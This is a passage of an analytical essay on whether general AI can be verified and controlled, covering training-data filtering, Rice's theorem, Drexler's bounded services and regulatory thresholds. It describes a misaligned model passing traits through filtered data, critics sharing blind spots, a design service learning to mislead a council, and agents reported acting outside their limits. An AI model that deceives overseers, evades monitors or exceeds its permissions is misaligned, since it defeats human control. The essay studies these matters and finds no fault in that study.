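Filtering the training data seems to last better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training language models with 6.9 billion weights. This did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through as many as 10,000 steps of training on 300 million words and word fragments of relevant text. That is a substantial barrier, though a well-funded attacker could presumably train them for longer.

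Developers can therefore keep specific knowledge out of a general model without making it worse at other things. But these models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance after a search tool found it. Filtering had removed certain facts but left the ability to read, reason and apply new material. A model that reasons well enough might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains, as Ruthenis predicted of general systems. Models with 6.9 billion weights are too weak to show whether a much stronger model could do this.

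Filters can also miss what developers want them to catch. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. This model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers threw out any that contained a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 911. The remaining sequences would have looked harmless to a person reading them, but fine-tuning another model on them could still make it misaligned.

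The two models in that experiment started out the same, which probably made the transfer easier. Still, developers often train specialised models on the output of general ones, as Ficek and colleagues did with GLM-5.2's solutions. Inspecting that output may not be enough, so developers may also need to test the model that produced it.

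## What can be proved about a general system before it runs

Tests of a fine-tuned model can miss a fault that appears only when a message contains a particular trigger, whereas a proof could cover every possible message. Several writers argue that such proofs are possible for narrow systems but impossible for general ones, which would be a difference in kind that matters for control. They base this on two theorems about computer programs.

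### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is the task of determining which will happen for any program and input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no checker can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes another program's code as input and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the checker answers yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the checker answers no, Contrary stops. Now the programmer gives Contrary its own code. Whichever answer the checker gives, Contrary does the opposite, so the checker was not perfect.

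The same problem defeats a perfect safety checker. Suppose a company wants to decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a customer's files. Take any program P, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run P in a sealed simulation, where it cannot touch real files.
2. Delete the customer's files.

The new program reaches the second instruction only if P stops. If the company's checker could always tell whether the new program ever deletes files, it could therefore also tell whether P stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any other forbidden action.

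Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns questions about which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No checker can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem does not cover questions about the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, or questions with a fixed time limit. An engineer can find out whether a program deletes anything in its first million steps on a given input by simulating those steps.

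### From programs to AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the two-instruction argument to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They asked whether a control program could stop it whenever it was about to harm people and let it act the rest of the time. Such a program would have to predict harm, and no program can do that in every case. They connected the theorem to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. Yuan (2021) reported that Alfonseca expected full control of human-level AI to be impossible too, and asked whether anyone could control a human being in all circumstances.

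The paper claims less than its title suggests. It says that people can predict many particular programs, and that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

Forrest Landry's argument is much stronger. On The Jim Rutt Show, he compared an AI system to a message from an alien civilisation, which analysts must judge safe or unsafe before anyone reads it. In his view, safety requires people to know a system's inputs, model its workings, predict its outputs, compare them with a standard and block the bad ones. He thinks people can do none of this well enough for a general system. His reasons include Rice's theorem and arguments from physics.

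In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry says Rice's theorem means nobody can establish, in general, that a system will be even 10% aligned over ten minutes. That does not follow, because the theorem doesn't cover what a system does within a fixed time limit. It also doesn't rule out estimating how often a particular system fails.

Rutt objected that engineers cannot guarantee a bridge against every earthquake, yet they make bridges safe enough to use. He suggested sending a language model a million test prompts and studying the results. Landry replied that bridge engineers have equations that predict how a structure will behave, while AI developers have nothing comparable. He agreed that mass testing made sense, but pointed out that a model's outputs can affect its later inputs, as when people publish a chatbot's answers and the next version trains on them. This feedback is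 a good reason to distrust old test results, but its severity varies and it has little to do with Rice's theorem.

Other parts of the case have even less to do with computability. One reader of *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, an essay inspired by Landry, took its key claim to be that machines and humans need different environments. Only evidence about machines and economies could show whether that difference leads to disaster.

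In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) distinguishes narrow from general AI by the logical theories each needs. In this account, narrow systems stay within theories such as the arithmetic of the real numbers, while general systems also need the arithmetic of whole numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement in real-number arithmetic, but no such procedure exists for whole-number arithmetic. Whole numbers are harder because they can encode programs, so a statement about whole numbers can amount to a statement that some program stops.

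Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite their own code, and proves that if the rewriting rules meet certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a system will still be safe after its next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate, and counts such a system as narrow.

This conclusion is too strong. A program that rewrites itself every night to print the next whole number never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will never delete a file. The definition is also odd because it would make a language model with fixed weights narrow, and could make a spam filter general if it kept retraining itself.

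### Where the line falls

A controller with ten bits of memory has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Suppose it runs the traffic lights at a crossroads, and an engineer wants to prove that it never shows green in both directions. The engineer lists the starting state and every state the controller can reach from it in one step, for every possible sensor reading. The engineer then adds every state it can reach from those, and repeats this until no new ones appear. The list can't exceed 1,024 states. If none of them shows green in both directions, the proof is complete, and it holds however long the controller runs.

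This method can fail even on a script of a few lines. Mathematicians have restated the Riemann hypothesis as a claim about every whole number, so a script could test the numbers in turn and stop if it found a counterexample. The script does only this one narrow task, yet nobody had a verified proof that it would run for ever until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. No checker can determine whether every script with unlimited loops and memory will stop.

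It can be hard to prove whether even a very small program will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that write symbols on an endless tape. One machine with five internal states and two symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. At the time of their paper, nobody had proved whether about 40 others of that size would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the remaining cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

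*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) contrasts a fixed noughts-and-crosses program, which people can verify and fully control, with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Nearly all real products fall between these extremes, but the paper leaves easier versions of the control problem for future work.

| System | Breadth | Memory and running time | Can a checker always settle what it will do? |
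|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-bit traffic-light controller | Narrow | Small and fixed | Yes, almost instantly |
| AlphaGo on its own computers | Narrow | Huge but fixed | In principle, but not in practice |
| Scripts with unlimited loops and memory | Often narrow | Unlimited | No |
| Language model with fixed weights, a length limit and no tools | General | Huge but fixed | In principle, but not in practice |
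| Assistant that can write and run any program, with unlimited memory | General | Unlimited | No |

The language model in the fourth row does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word and stops at its length limit, so the halting problem doesn't arise. The number of possible prompts is also finite. If the model recognises 100,000 words and word fragments and accepts a thousand at a time, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length prompts.

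So the theorems establish a difference in kind between bounded and unbounded computation, and both categories include narrow and general systems. Developers can move an assistant from the bounded category to the unbounded one by connecting it to a tool that runs programs, without changing its weights.

### Proving something about one design

The theorems concern checkers that must work for all programs, whereas a developer needs a proof about only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

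Such proofs take a lot of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The original proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. AI is greatly reducing the work involved, as Claude's part in the Riemann proof suggests.

But a proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Never green in both directions" is easy to state exactly, but nobody has an exact statement of "never harms the user". Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the machine's language contains an explicit instruction that harms humans. An assistant has no such instruction, and the same sentence about drug doses may help a nurse and harm someone else.

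Software is also easier to verify when programmers write it with a proof in mind, as the seL4 team did. Training produces an assistant's weights without any such plan. Landry's alien message is a fair comparison here because developers have to work out what they have received.

CSER suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, which would remove the assumption that Alfonseca and colleagues need. An assistant like Astra would then lose much of its usefulness, since people want it to write software and try it out. A time limit on each program would preserve more of that usefulness. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may remain unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

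### The cost of checking finite machines

Every real computer has limited memory and therefore a finite number of states. If it runs without new input, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could in principle wait to see which happens.

Checking every state is difficult because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 41 billion digits. Good checkers can handle enormous groups of states at once, but no known method does this efficiently for every program.

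Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point against Melo and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that developers build AI only from machines that are certain to halt. Chess, for instance, is finite but too large for anyone to check in full. Gumbau Mezquita adds that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether the property holds on finite machines of every size. This limit matters less to a hospital, which needs a certificate only for the machine it has bought, though it would need a new certificate after each upgrade.

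Some questions also fall outside Rice's theorem because they involve time limits. Alfonseca and colleagues had used the theorem to argue that no checker can decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that intelligence depends partly on speed, since people would think less of ChatGPT if it took a year to answer each question. Rice's theorem covers only what a program outputs, so it does not apply to a question that also depends on how long the program takes. Many safety requirements depend on time in this way, such as a rule that a car must brake within a fifth of a second. Fox stresses, however, that a question outside the theorem may still be undecidable for other reasons.

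### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

A checker that is allowed to reject safe programs doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Linux, for example, lets people load small programs into the core of the operating system, but its checker rejects a program if it can't show that every loop will end. Some of the rejected programs would have been harmless.

For programs in general, a checker that never approves an unsafe program must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, engineers could add those as exceptions and have a perfect checker, which Rice's theorem rules out. A checker could avoid approving unsafe programs by rejecting everything, so its usefulness depends on whether it approves the programs people need.

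Gumbau Mezquita describes what an AI system would lose under several arrangements for checking its safety. If it must attach a proof of safety to each action, it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long or too hard to find. If it may plan only a few steps ahead, a checker can examine all its plans, but the system will miss later consequences. If it must stop for a new check after every change to itself, its users have to wait.

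The paper also argues that an adequate supervisor for a general system must be general too, and would then need its own supervisor, and so on. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to Understanding AI, mathematicians ran several Lean proof-checkers on the Riemann proof, and the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. These checkers are far simpler than Claude and could not have found the proof. At least for work that comes with a proof, this also counts against Thane Ruthenis's view that any supervisor simple enough to trust would be unable to keep up.

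According to another of the paper's theorems, a system can always pass a check that a finite number of its responses are correct, yet behave badly in other cases. This weakness of testing applies to a pocket calculator as much as to an assistant. Checking the code can do better. For example, if a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, a one-line proof shows that every output is even, without testing any of them.

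Engineers can use such proofs even when they can't prove anything about the assistant itself. Suppose an assistant helps run a chemical plant where two valves must never be open together. The engineers could pass all its commands through a ten-bit controller and check the controller's 1,024 states as they would for the traffic lights, treating every possible command as a possible sensor reading. The proof would hold whatever the assistant did, provided it had no other way to move the valves. But the assistant could not open both valves even in an emergency when doing so was right. The proof also would not cover what the assistant might persuade a human operator to do by hand.

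## Containing AI inside a structure of bounded services

A ten-bit controller can stop two valves from opening together even if nobody understands the assistant that sends it commands. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea on a much larger scale. He argued that people could get everything they want from a general AI by combining many services, each with a limited job. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

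### Services that build other services

A bounded service delivers a defined result with limited resources in limited time. One of Drexler's main examples is translation. The service receives a document, returns it in another language, and is then done. It may need to know a great deal about law, chemistry and human psychology to translate well. Drexler does not object to such broad knowledge as long as the task and the resources are limited.

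These limits matter because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns open-ended goals. A system whose goal was to raise a company's profits indefinitely would have reason to acquire money and computing power and to stop people from switching it off, because these help with almost any long-term goal. A translation service gains nothing from computing power it could use only next year. If its developers score it on cost as well as quality, any work that doesn't improve the translation lowers its score.

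This argument concerns what training rewards, but a network may learn something else. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, for example, also made it give harmful advice. A deadline or budget is therefore more dependable if separate software enforces it, such as by cutting off the service's computing time.

Drexler's set of services can take on new jobs because some of the services develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service turns the request into a specification, another collects examples, another trains candidate networks, and another tests them. The hospital receives a network with fixed weights and no means of building other AI systems. The set can eventually cover almost any task, although no single service is a general agent.

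Thane Ruthenis located general intelligence in a planner that writes its own new routines. Drexler assigns that work to a development process outside any one system, where people can inspect the steps and test each product before use. AI research can also speed up without any system rewriting itself, as services take over researchers' tasks one at a time. Drexler thought basic research on better algorithms would need little human oversight as long as people watched the applications closely. Research and applications are harder to keep separate now that laboratories use their general assistants to help make the next ones.

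### Planning a bridge

Drexler uses engineering design to show how services could handle a large task. In his scheme, one layer communicates with people, another turns their wishes into technical requirements, and a core generates, simulates and scores designs. A town that wanted to replace an old road bridge for £40 million within three years might extend the scheme as follows.

| Role | Who does it | What they can see | What they produce | Limit |
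|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the brief | One AI service | Interviews with councillors and residents | A list of requirements | Two days |
| Propose | Four AI services, working separately | The brief and a survey of the site | One design each, with a cost estimate | Three days and a fixed amount of computing |
| Criticise | Three AI services and an ordinary structural simulator | The designs, but not which service made each one | A list of faults and risks | One day |
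| Decide | The council and a chartered engineer | The designs, estimates and criticisms | A choice, or a request for new designs | Two weeks |
| Carry out | Separate AI services for buying materials, scheduling builders and so on | Only the part of the plan each one needs | Orders and timetables | A spending limit for each |
| Monitor | One AI service and human inspectors | Invoices, sensor readings and the approved plan | Reports to the engineer | No power to change the plan |

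Suppose one design puts a pier where floods would wash away the riverbed beneath it. A critic may notice the flaw, or the engineer may if no critic does. If the council approves the design anyway, the monitoring service may still detect early movement in time for repairs. Rejecting the design early wastes only a few days of computing. The council keeps the job of getting the bridge built rather than giving it to an AI service.

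How developers score the services that propose designs also matters. Suppose a bridge would be worth 8 points to the town, and an honest description has a 50% chance of winning the council's approval. If developers score the service on the average benefit it produces, the honest description scores 0.5 × 8 = 4. A description that plays down the traffic noise might have a 90% chance of approval and score 7.2, so the service would learn to mislead the council. Drexler would instead score the expected result assuming the council accepts the design. Both descriptions then score 8, so misleading the council brings no advantage.

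Drexler admits that competition could undo this. If towns choose among rival design services, the services with the most appealing proposals will win the most work, even if their bridges are worse. Bridges are an especially hard case because some faults take decades to appear.

Dividing the work also has a drawback. The purchasing service receives a list of beams without the reasons for them, so it can't determine whether a cheaper beam would do just as well. It has to send the question back to the designers, whereas a single agent with the whole plan could change the order itself.

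### The update for language models

Drexler's report came out shortly before GPT-2, one of the first widely known large language models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique from 2023, argues that the report left readers picturing a separate model trained from scratch for each task. General models made it cheaper to automate many tasks. In the critique's invented example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and another $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating one task costs $1 trillion either way, but automating ten costs $1.009 trillion with the general model instead of $10 trillion.

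In this example, companies would quickly go from automating almost nothing to almost everything, so the economy could change suddenly even if the models improved gradually. According to the critique, some specialisation is still likely, because a small model for one job is cheaper to run.

Drexler published his own update in 2023, proposing an "open agency", a structure of separate roles, as an alternative to a single opaque agent. People supply the goal as a prompt. Generative models write many different plans, most of which nobody will use, and other models compare and criticise them. People choose a plan with this help, and separate agents carry it out in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Drexler intends this for jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, for which people already rely on organisations. A single agent can do narrow jobs that need fast decisions, such as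 driving a car or playing a board game.

The open agency specifies roles but not which systems fill them. In Drexler's words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". One very capable model could in principle do all the work in the bridge table except that of the council, the engineer, the inspectors and the simulator.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay from June 2025, he argued that specialised models would become more common because they are cheap to train. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text. Developers usually increase the text in proportion to the number of weights, *N*, so

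training compute ∝ N × N = N²

A model with a tenth as many weights therefore needs only a hundredth of the compute. The compute for one model with 500 billion weights would be enough for 100 models with 50 billion each, or ten times as many weights in total. The gain in knowledge would be less than tenfold, because all 100 models would need to learn much of the same material, including English. Drexler adds that specialisation has been slow partly because people who understand cardiology or materials science rarely know how to train models. He expects AI assistants to help them.

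Drexler restated his position more recently in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in January. He compares his structure to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which nobody understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole. He argues that people can trust the results of such a structure without trusting every part of it.

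### The same model in every role

That argument is weaker if the parts are copies of one model. Suppose each critic of the bridge designs misses 10% of serious faults. If three critics make mistakes independently, only 0.1% of serious faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

Now suppose the critics are copies of one model, and half the faults it misses are ones that no copy can ever detect, perhaps because its training text contained a common misconception about riverbeds. Those undetectable faults are 5% of the total, so the critics will miss at least 5% however many copies there are. With three copies, assuming the critics were independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of fifty. The problem is worse if the same model also produced the designs, because the misconception that caused a fault would also keep the critics from detecting it.

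*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* raises this concern for the whole economy, because models adapted from one base model may all inherit its flaws. According to the paper, governments would at least have fewer companies to monitor, since only a few can afford to make the best base models.

Drexler proposes using critics that differ in their training, prompts and information, and having them compete to find faults. In the bridge example, the structural simulator provides the most independent check because it isn't a language model. Changing only the prompts helps less, because the critics still share the same weights. Buying critics from three companies should help more, unless those companies trained their models on one another's output.

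Giving a model a narrow role also does not narrow its abilities. A purchasing service that runs on Astra can still write software and discuss medicine. But the structure can limit what information the service receives and what its output affects. If it can act only by ordering from approved suppliers up to a fixed sum, it has few ways to use its other skills.

People could also put spending limits and deadlines on a single general agent, but dividing the work means that each part needs fewer permissions. An agent managing the whole bridge project would need access to the residents' interviews, the money and the builders' timetable, whereas no service in the table needs all three. This advantage holds even if every service runs on the same model, as long as the copies can't freely share information.

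Readers of the 2023 critique debated in the comments whether copies of a model count as one entity. One commenter argued that the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values, with no factions among them, so AI was moving away from Drexler's picture. The critique's author replied that the values depended partly on the prompt, and that the copies did not coordinate to pursue long-term goals. Whether copies of later models count as one entity depends partly on how much companies let them share memory and communicate.

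### Whether a single agent would do better

Richard Ngo presented Drexler with a dilemma in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Ngo thought it likely that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything. He was more worried about what would happen after that.

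Some tasks are hard to divide. Ngo gave the example of his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share that impression, or how one would pass it to another that wrote the sentences. He also pointed out that training a whole system together often works better than joining parts that people designed, because people don't know the best way to divide the thinking. Since humans use the same mental abilities for most tasks, building those abilities separately into every service might be wasteful.

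Ngo has largely been proved right about how developers build AI, since one language model can now write essays, check contracts and plan journeys. But this doesn't show that one agent should run a whole project. In an open agency, a single model could write all of Ngo's essay and then pass it to critics. This avoids splitting up the impression, but the writing service is now powerful and hard to check, which is the other half of the dilemma.

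The writer Gwern Branwen made a different case for integrated agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than AI that only gives information and leaves every action to people, because agents can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. Gwern also expects agents to be faster, because they don't have to wait for a person.

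Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the waiting matters. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, then even with infinitely fast machines

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / h

If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading firm's delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the firm's speed, while a rival without a supervisor can exceed that limit. Human judgement can also stop being useful. In chess contests where people play with the help of programs, good players once added a great deal by choosing among the suggested moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

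For the bridge, suppose design takes 48 weeks and the council's decision takes two. Removing the council would save only 4% of the planning time, so few people would suggest it. If AI cuts the design work to one week, the decision takes up two thirds of the planning time and looks like the main obstacle. But the builders may still need two years, so removing the council would shorten the whole project by less than 2%. The pressure to remove people is much stronger in trading or software, where no slow physical work follows.

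Gwern's point about learning is weaker against Drexler's proposal than against purely advisory AI, because Drexler allows services to be agents, and one service can choose the training data for another. Drexler agrees that computers will take over decisions in trading and missile defence, where speed matters. He thinks strategy is different, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people can choose among them quickly if they must. Governments can also plan their response to an emergency in advance, as the United States did over decades with a nuclear strategy that allows for a very fast response.

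Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. Ngo doubts this, because a company has no reason to keep the post of chief executive if the person in it can't improve on an AI system's advice. The company might then join its services into one system and give that system an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. It could happen even if every service worked as its developers intended, because the company would have removed the limits.

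### The part that joins the others

Someone or something has to choose which services to use and in what order. Ngo argues that an AI overseer with this job would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents and world models supports part of this argument. It also applies to a group of services treated as a single agent, provided the group meets the same conditions. The world model could be spread among the services, but an overseer that plans the whole job is likely to hold much of it.

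In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler accepts that the coordinating model must be general, and argues that generality then becomes one specialised role among others. The coordinator needs enough knowledge to choose what to ask, but not enough to answer every question itself. His example is Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He suggests that developers could limit a coordinator's knowledge by filtering its training data, and also limit which specialists it can call.

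The restriction on specialists probably matters more. Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using facts in its prompt, and a coordinator's job is to use information from elsewhere. The coordinator's own ignorance would therefore offer little protection if it could consult an expert model.

Drexler acknowledges that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources, and that services that are harmless separately could become dangerous when combined in new ways. He concludes that dangerous abilities need not come from large models made by well-known companies. A regulator who looked only at the largest models could therefore miss them.

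The town's bridge project has no AI coordinator, because people fixed the order of the steps in advance. The fixed order makes the project easy to control but bad at handling surprises. If the builders find an unexploded bomb in the river, somebody has to work out which services to call and what to tell them. The town can leave that to the engineer, let an AI coordinator suggest a response, or let the coordinator act by itself. Each decision that people hand over to the coordinator makes the collection of services behave more like a general agent, so the two differ in degree.

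### The pull towards general systems

Even if bounded services work well, people may not choose them. Forrest Landry, interviewed on The Jim Rutt Show, sees benefits in narrow AI but expects market forces to push developers beyond it. He thinks many people believe general AI will solve almost any problem, much as people once hoped the internet would spread democracy and end loneliness. Business and military strategy add to the demand because planners have to take account of many fields at once.

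Landry also claims that the benefits of general AI are an illusion, because it would never act in people's interests. That claim depends on his impossibility argument, whose conclusion is stronger than the underlying theorems justify. The popularity of general assistants supports his prediction about the market, which doesn't depend on that argument.

A service can also turn into something like a general agent through small improvements. *Delegated agents in practice* argues that the more closely a company fits a service to one user's needs, the more the service resembles an agent acting for that user. A travel service might begin by listing flights, then learn the user's budget and diary, and eventually book whole trips without being asked. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that laboratories build agents because their customers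 want them.

Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents would offer no compelling advantage over a full range of services. He seems to have underestimated how much people value convenience. Someone with a tax return to file, a contract to format and a tennis court to book would rather explain all three jobs to one assistant than find three separate services. But that person mainly wants a single place to ask, and the assistant could provide it while passing each job to a service with limited access. The user might never notice the difference.

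In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses specialisation as one way to limit an AI system's capabilities. A system with fewer skills has fewer means of gaining power that people did not intend it to have. If it can design solar panels but can't persuade people or break into computers, for example, its developers have less to guard against. But some jobs need a wide range of skills, and a general system that quickly learns new tasks saves the expense of building a new system for each one. Specialisation could therefore be a much greater drawback in running a company than in translation, where little is lost.

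The benefit Carlsmith describes depends on the system actually lacking the other skills. A general model in a narrow role still has them, so a company that uses one gets the savings of generality but has to rely on permissions and supervision for safety.

### Control by the organisations that use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of the control over AI lies in these arrangements. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes what a system can do from the power people give it. An organisation can use a very capable model and still restrict its permissions, monitor its work and build in ways to stop it, as engineers do with other complicated systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to consist increasingly of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing the results.

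Making the model itself safe has limits. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't always tell whether the request comes from a legitimate business or a fraudster, because the same words could serve either. The email provider, the bank and the police have information that the model lacks, so they may be better placed to stop the fraud. This is a strong argument for controls outside the model in cases of misuse. Such controls are less reassuring against a capable agent that pursues a harmful aim of its own, because the organisation then has to restrain the system it relies on to do the work.

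Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Gwern about competition. They think businesses have good reason to avoid AI they can't control, because unreliable systems are bad for business. This argument is most convincing when the company itself is harmed by the mistakes. A builder whose purchasing service orders the wrong steel will soon restrict it. But if the service saves money by choosing a supplier that pollutes a river, most of the harm falls on other people, and the builder may gain a competitive advantage by not restricting it.

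In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe AI as transformative, expect rapid improvement to continue, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive, and they see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They call for institutional reform and consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against AI risks.

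Slow adoption would give organisations time to learn, but they may not use it. A company that starts using AI agents slowly may still replace the model behind them every few months, and the permissions it set for the old model may be too generous for the new one. In 2026, laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their agents had acted outside the limits set for them. If laboratories with this much expertise have this problem, a town council can't be expected to manage it alone. The council would need suppliers who test the limits and engineers with the authority to stop the work. It would also need some assurance that neighbouring towns can't save money by going without these suppliers and engineers.

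## Rules that separate narrow from general AI

A law could give the council that assurance, because it would bind the neighbouring towns too. But its drafters would have to specify which systems it covers, and generality, capability and autonomy all vary by degree. Legislators often set thresholds on quantities that vary continuously. A 30-mile-an-hour speed limit allows driving at 29 and forbids driving at 31, though 31 is barely more dangerous. A useful threshold is easy to check and covers most of the dangerous cases.

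### Three properties together

Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed such a line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (his word for capability). He would bar developers from building these systems until they can guarantee control over them. He would allow tool AI, which stays under its users' control, usually because it lacks at least one of the three properties.

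He worries least about systems with only one strong property, such as an auction-bidding bot, a small language model or AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but need much more care. The table simplifies the rules he suggests. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
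| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Any number, if the system exceeds the compute caps | Banned | Banned |

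Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that estimate. Nobody can yet provide both for a large language model with access to tools, so the fourth row would effectively be a ban for now.

The caps are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second when the system runs. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each ARC-AGI puzzle, which a person might solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching human speed would therefore take about 10²⁰ operations per second, so under the cap a system that needed as much computation as o3 could not go much faster than a person.

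Regulation takes years to set up, so Aguirre would start with the courts. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody had been careless. Courts already apply this rule, called strict liability, to explosives and wild animals. A developer could avoid strict liability and face the ordinary rules instead by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, among other grounds.

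### Four systems in the scheme

The next table applies Aguirre's definitions to four systems. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games without being told the rules. Astra came out after Aguirre wrote the definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Waymo driverless taxi | High | Low | Disputable |
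| MuZero | Low | High, according to Aguirre | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Disputable | High | Disputable |

Aguirre treats self-driving cars as autonomous and narrow, and leaves them out of his examples of high intelligence. But he defines high intelligence as expert-level performance on the tasks a system does best. A self-driving taxi that drives as well as a professional would meet that definition, and its developer would have to register it before training.

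MuZero is the oddest case; Aguirre counts it as general, presumably because one method could learn many games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network that had learned chess could not play Go.

Whether Astra counts as autonomous depends on whether the rule applies to the model or to the product. In a chat window it can only reply, so OpenAI could call that version passive. Aguirre anticipates this argument by counting a system as autonomous if people can easily make it act with little oversight, and Astra is easy to connect to a computer. Its intelligence is harder to judge, because Aguirre requires a general model to match experts across a broad range of tasks. Astra matches them in much of mathematics and programming, but it fell short of professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A regulator and OpenAI could therefore reasonably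 disagree about whether Astra belongs in the strictest category.

Systems similar to AlphaFold may still be harmful, even though AlphaFold scores low on two properties. Aguirre says an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models. It defines them as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. It exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Narrow systems fall under other parts of the Act, which regulate uses such as screening job applicants.

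Developers could dispute what counts as significant generality, and the European Commission thought it impossible to list every task that a general-purpose model must perform. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a substitute test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

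The number comes from the compute that developers typically use to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of words and word fragments

A model with a billion weights reaches the threshold of 10²³ operations when it is trained on about 17 trillion words and word fragments. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on 5.5 trillion words and fragments, which takes about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

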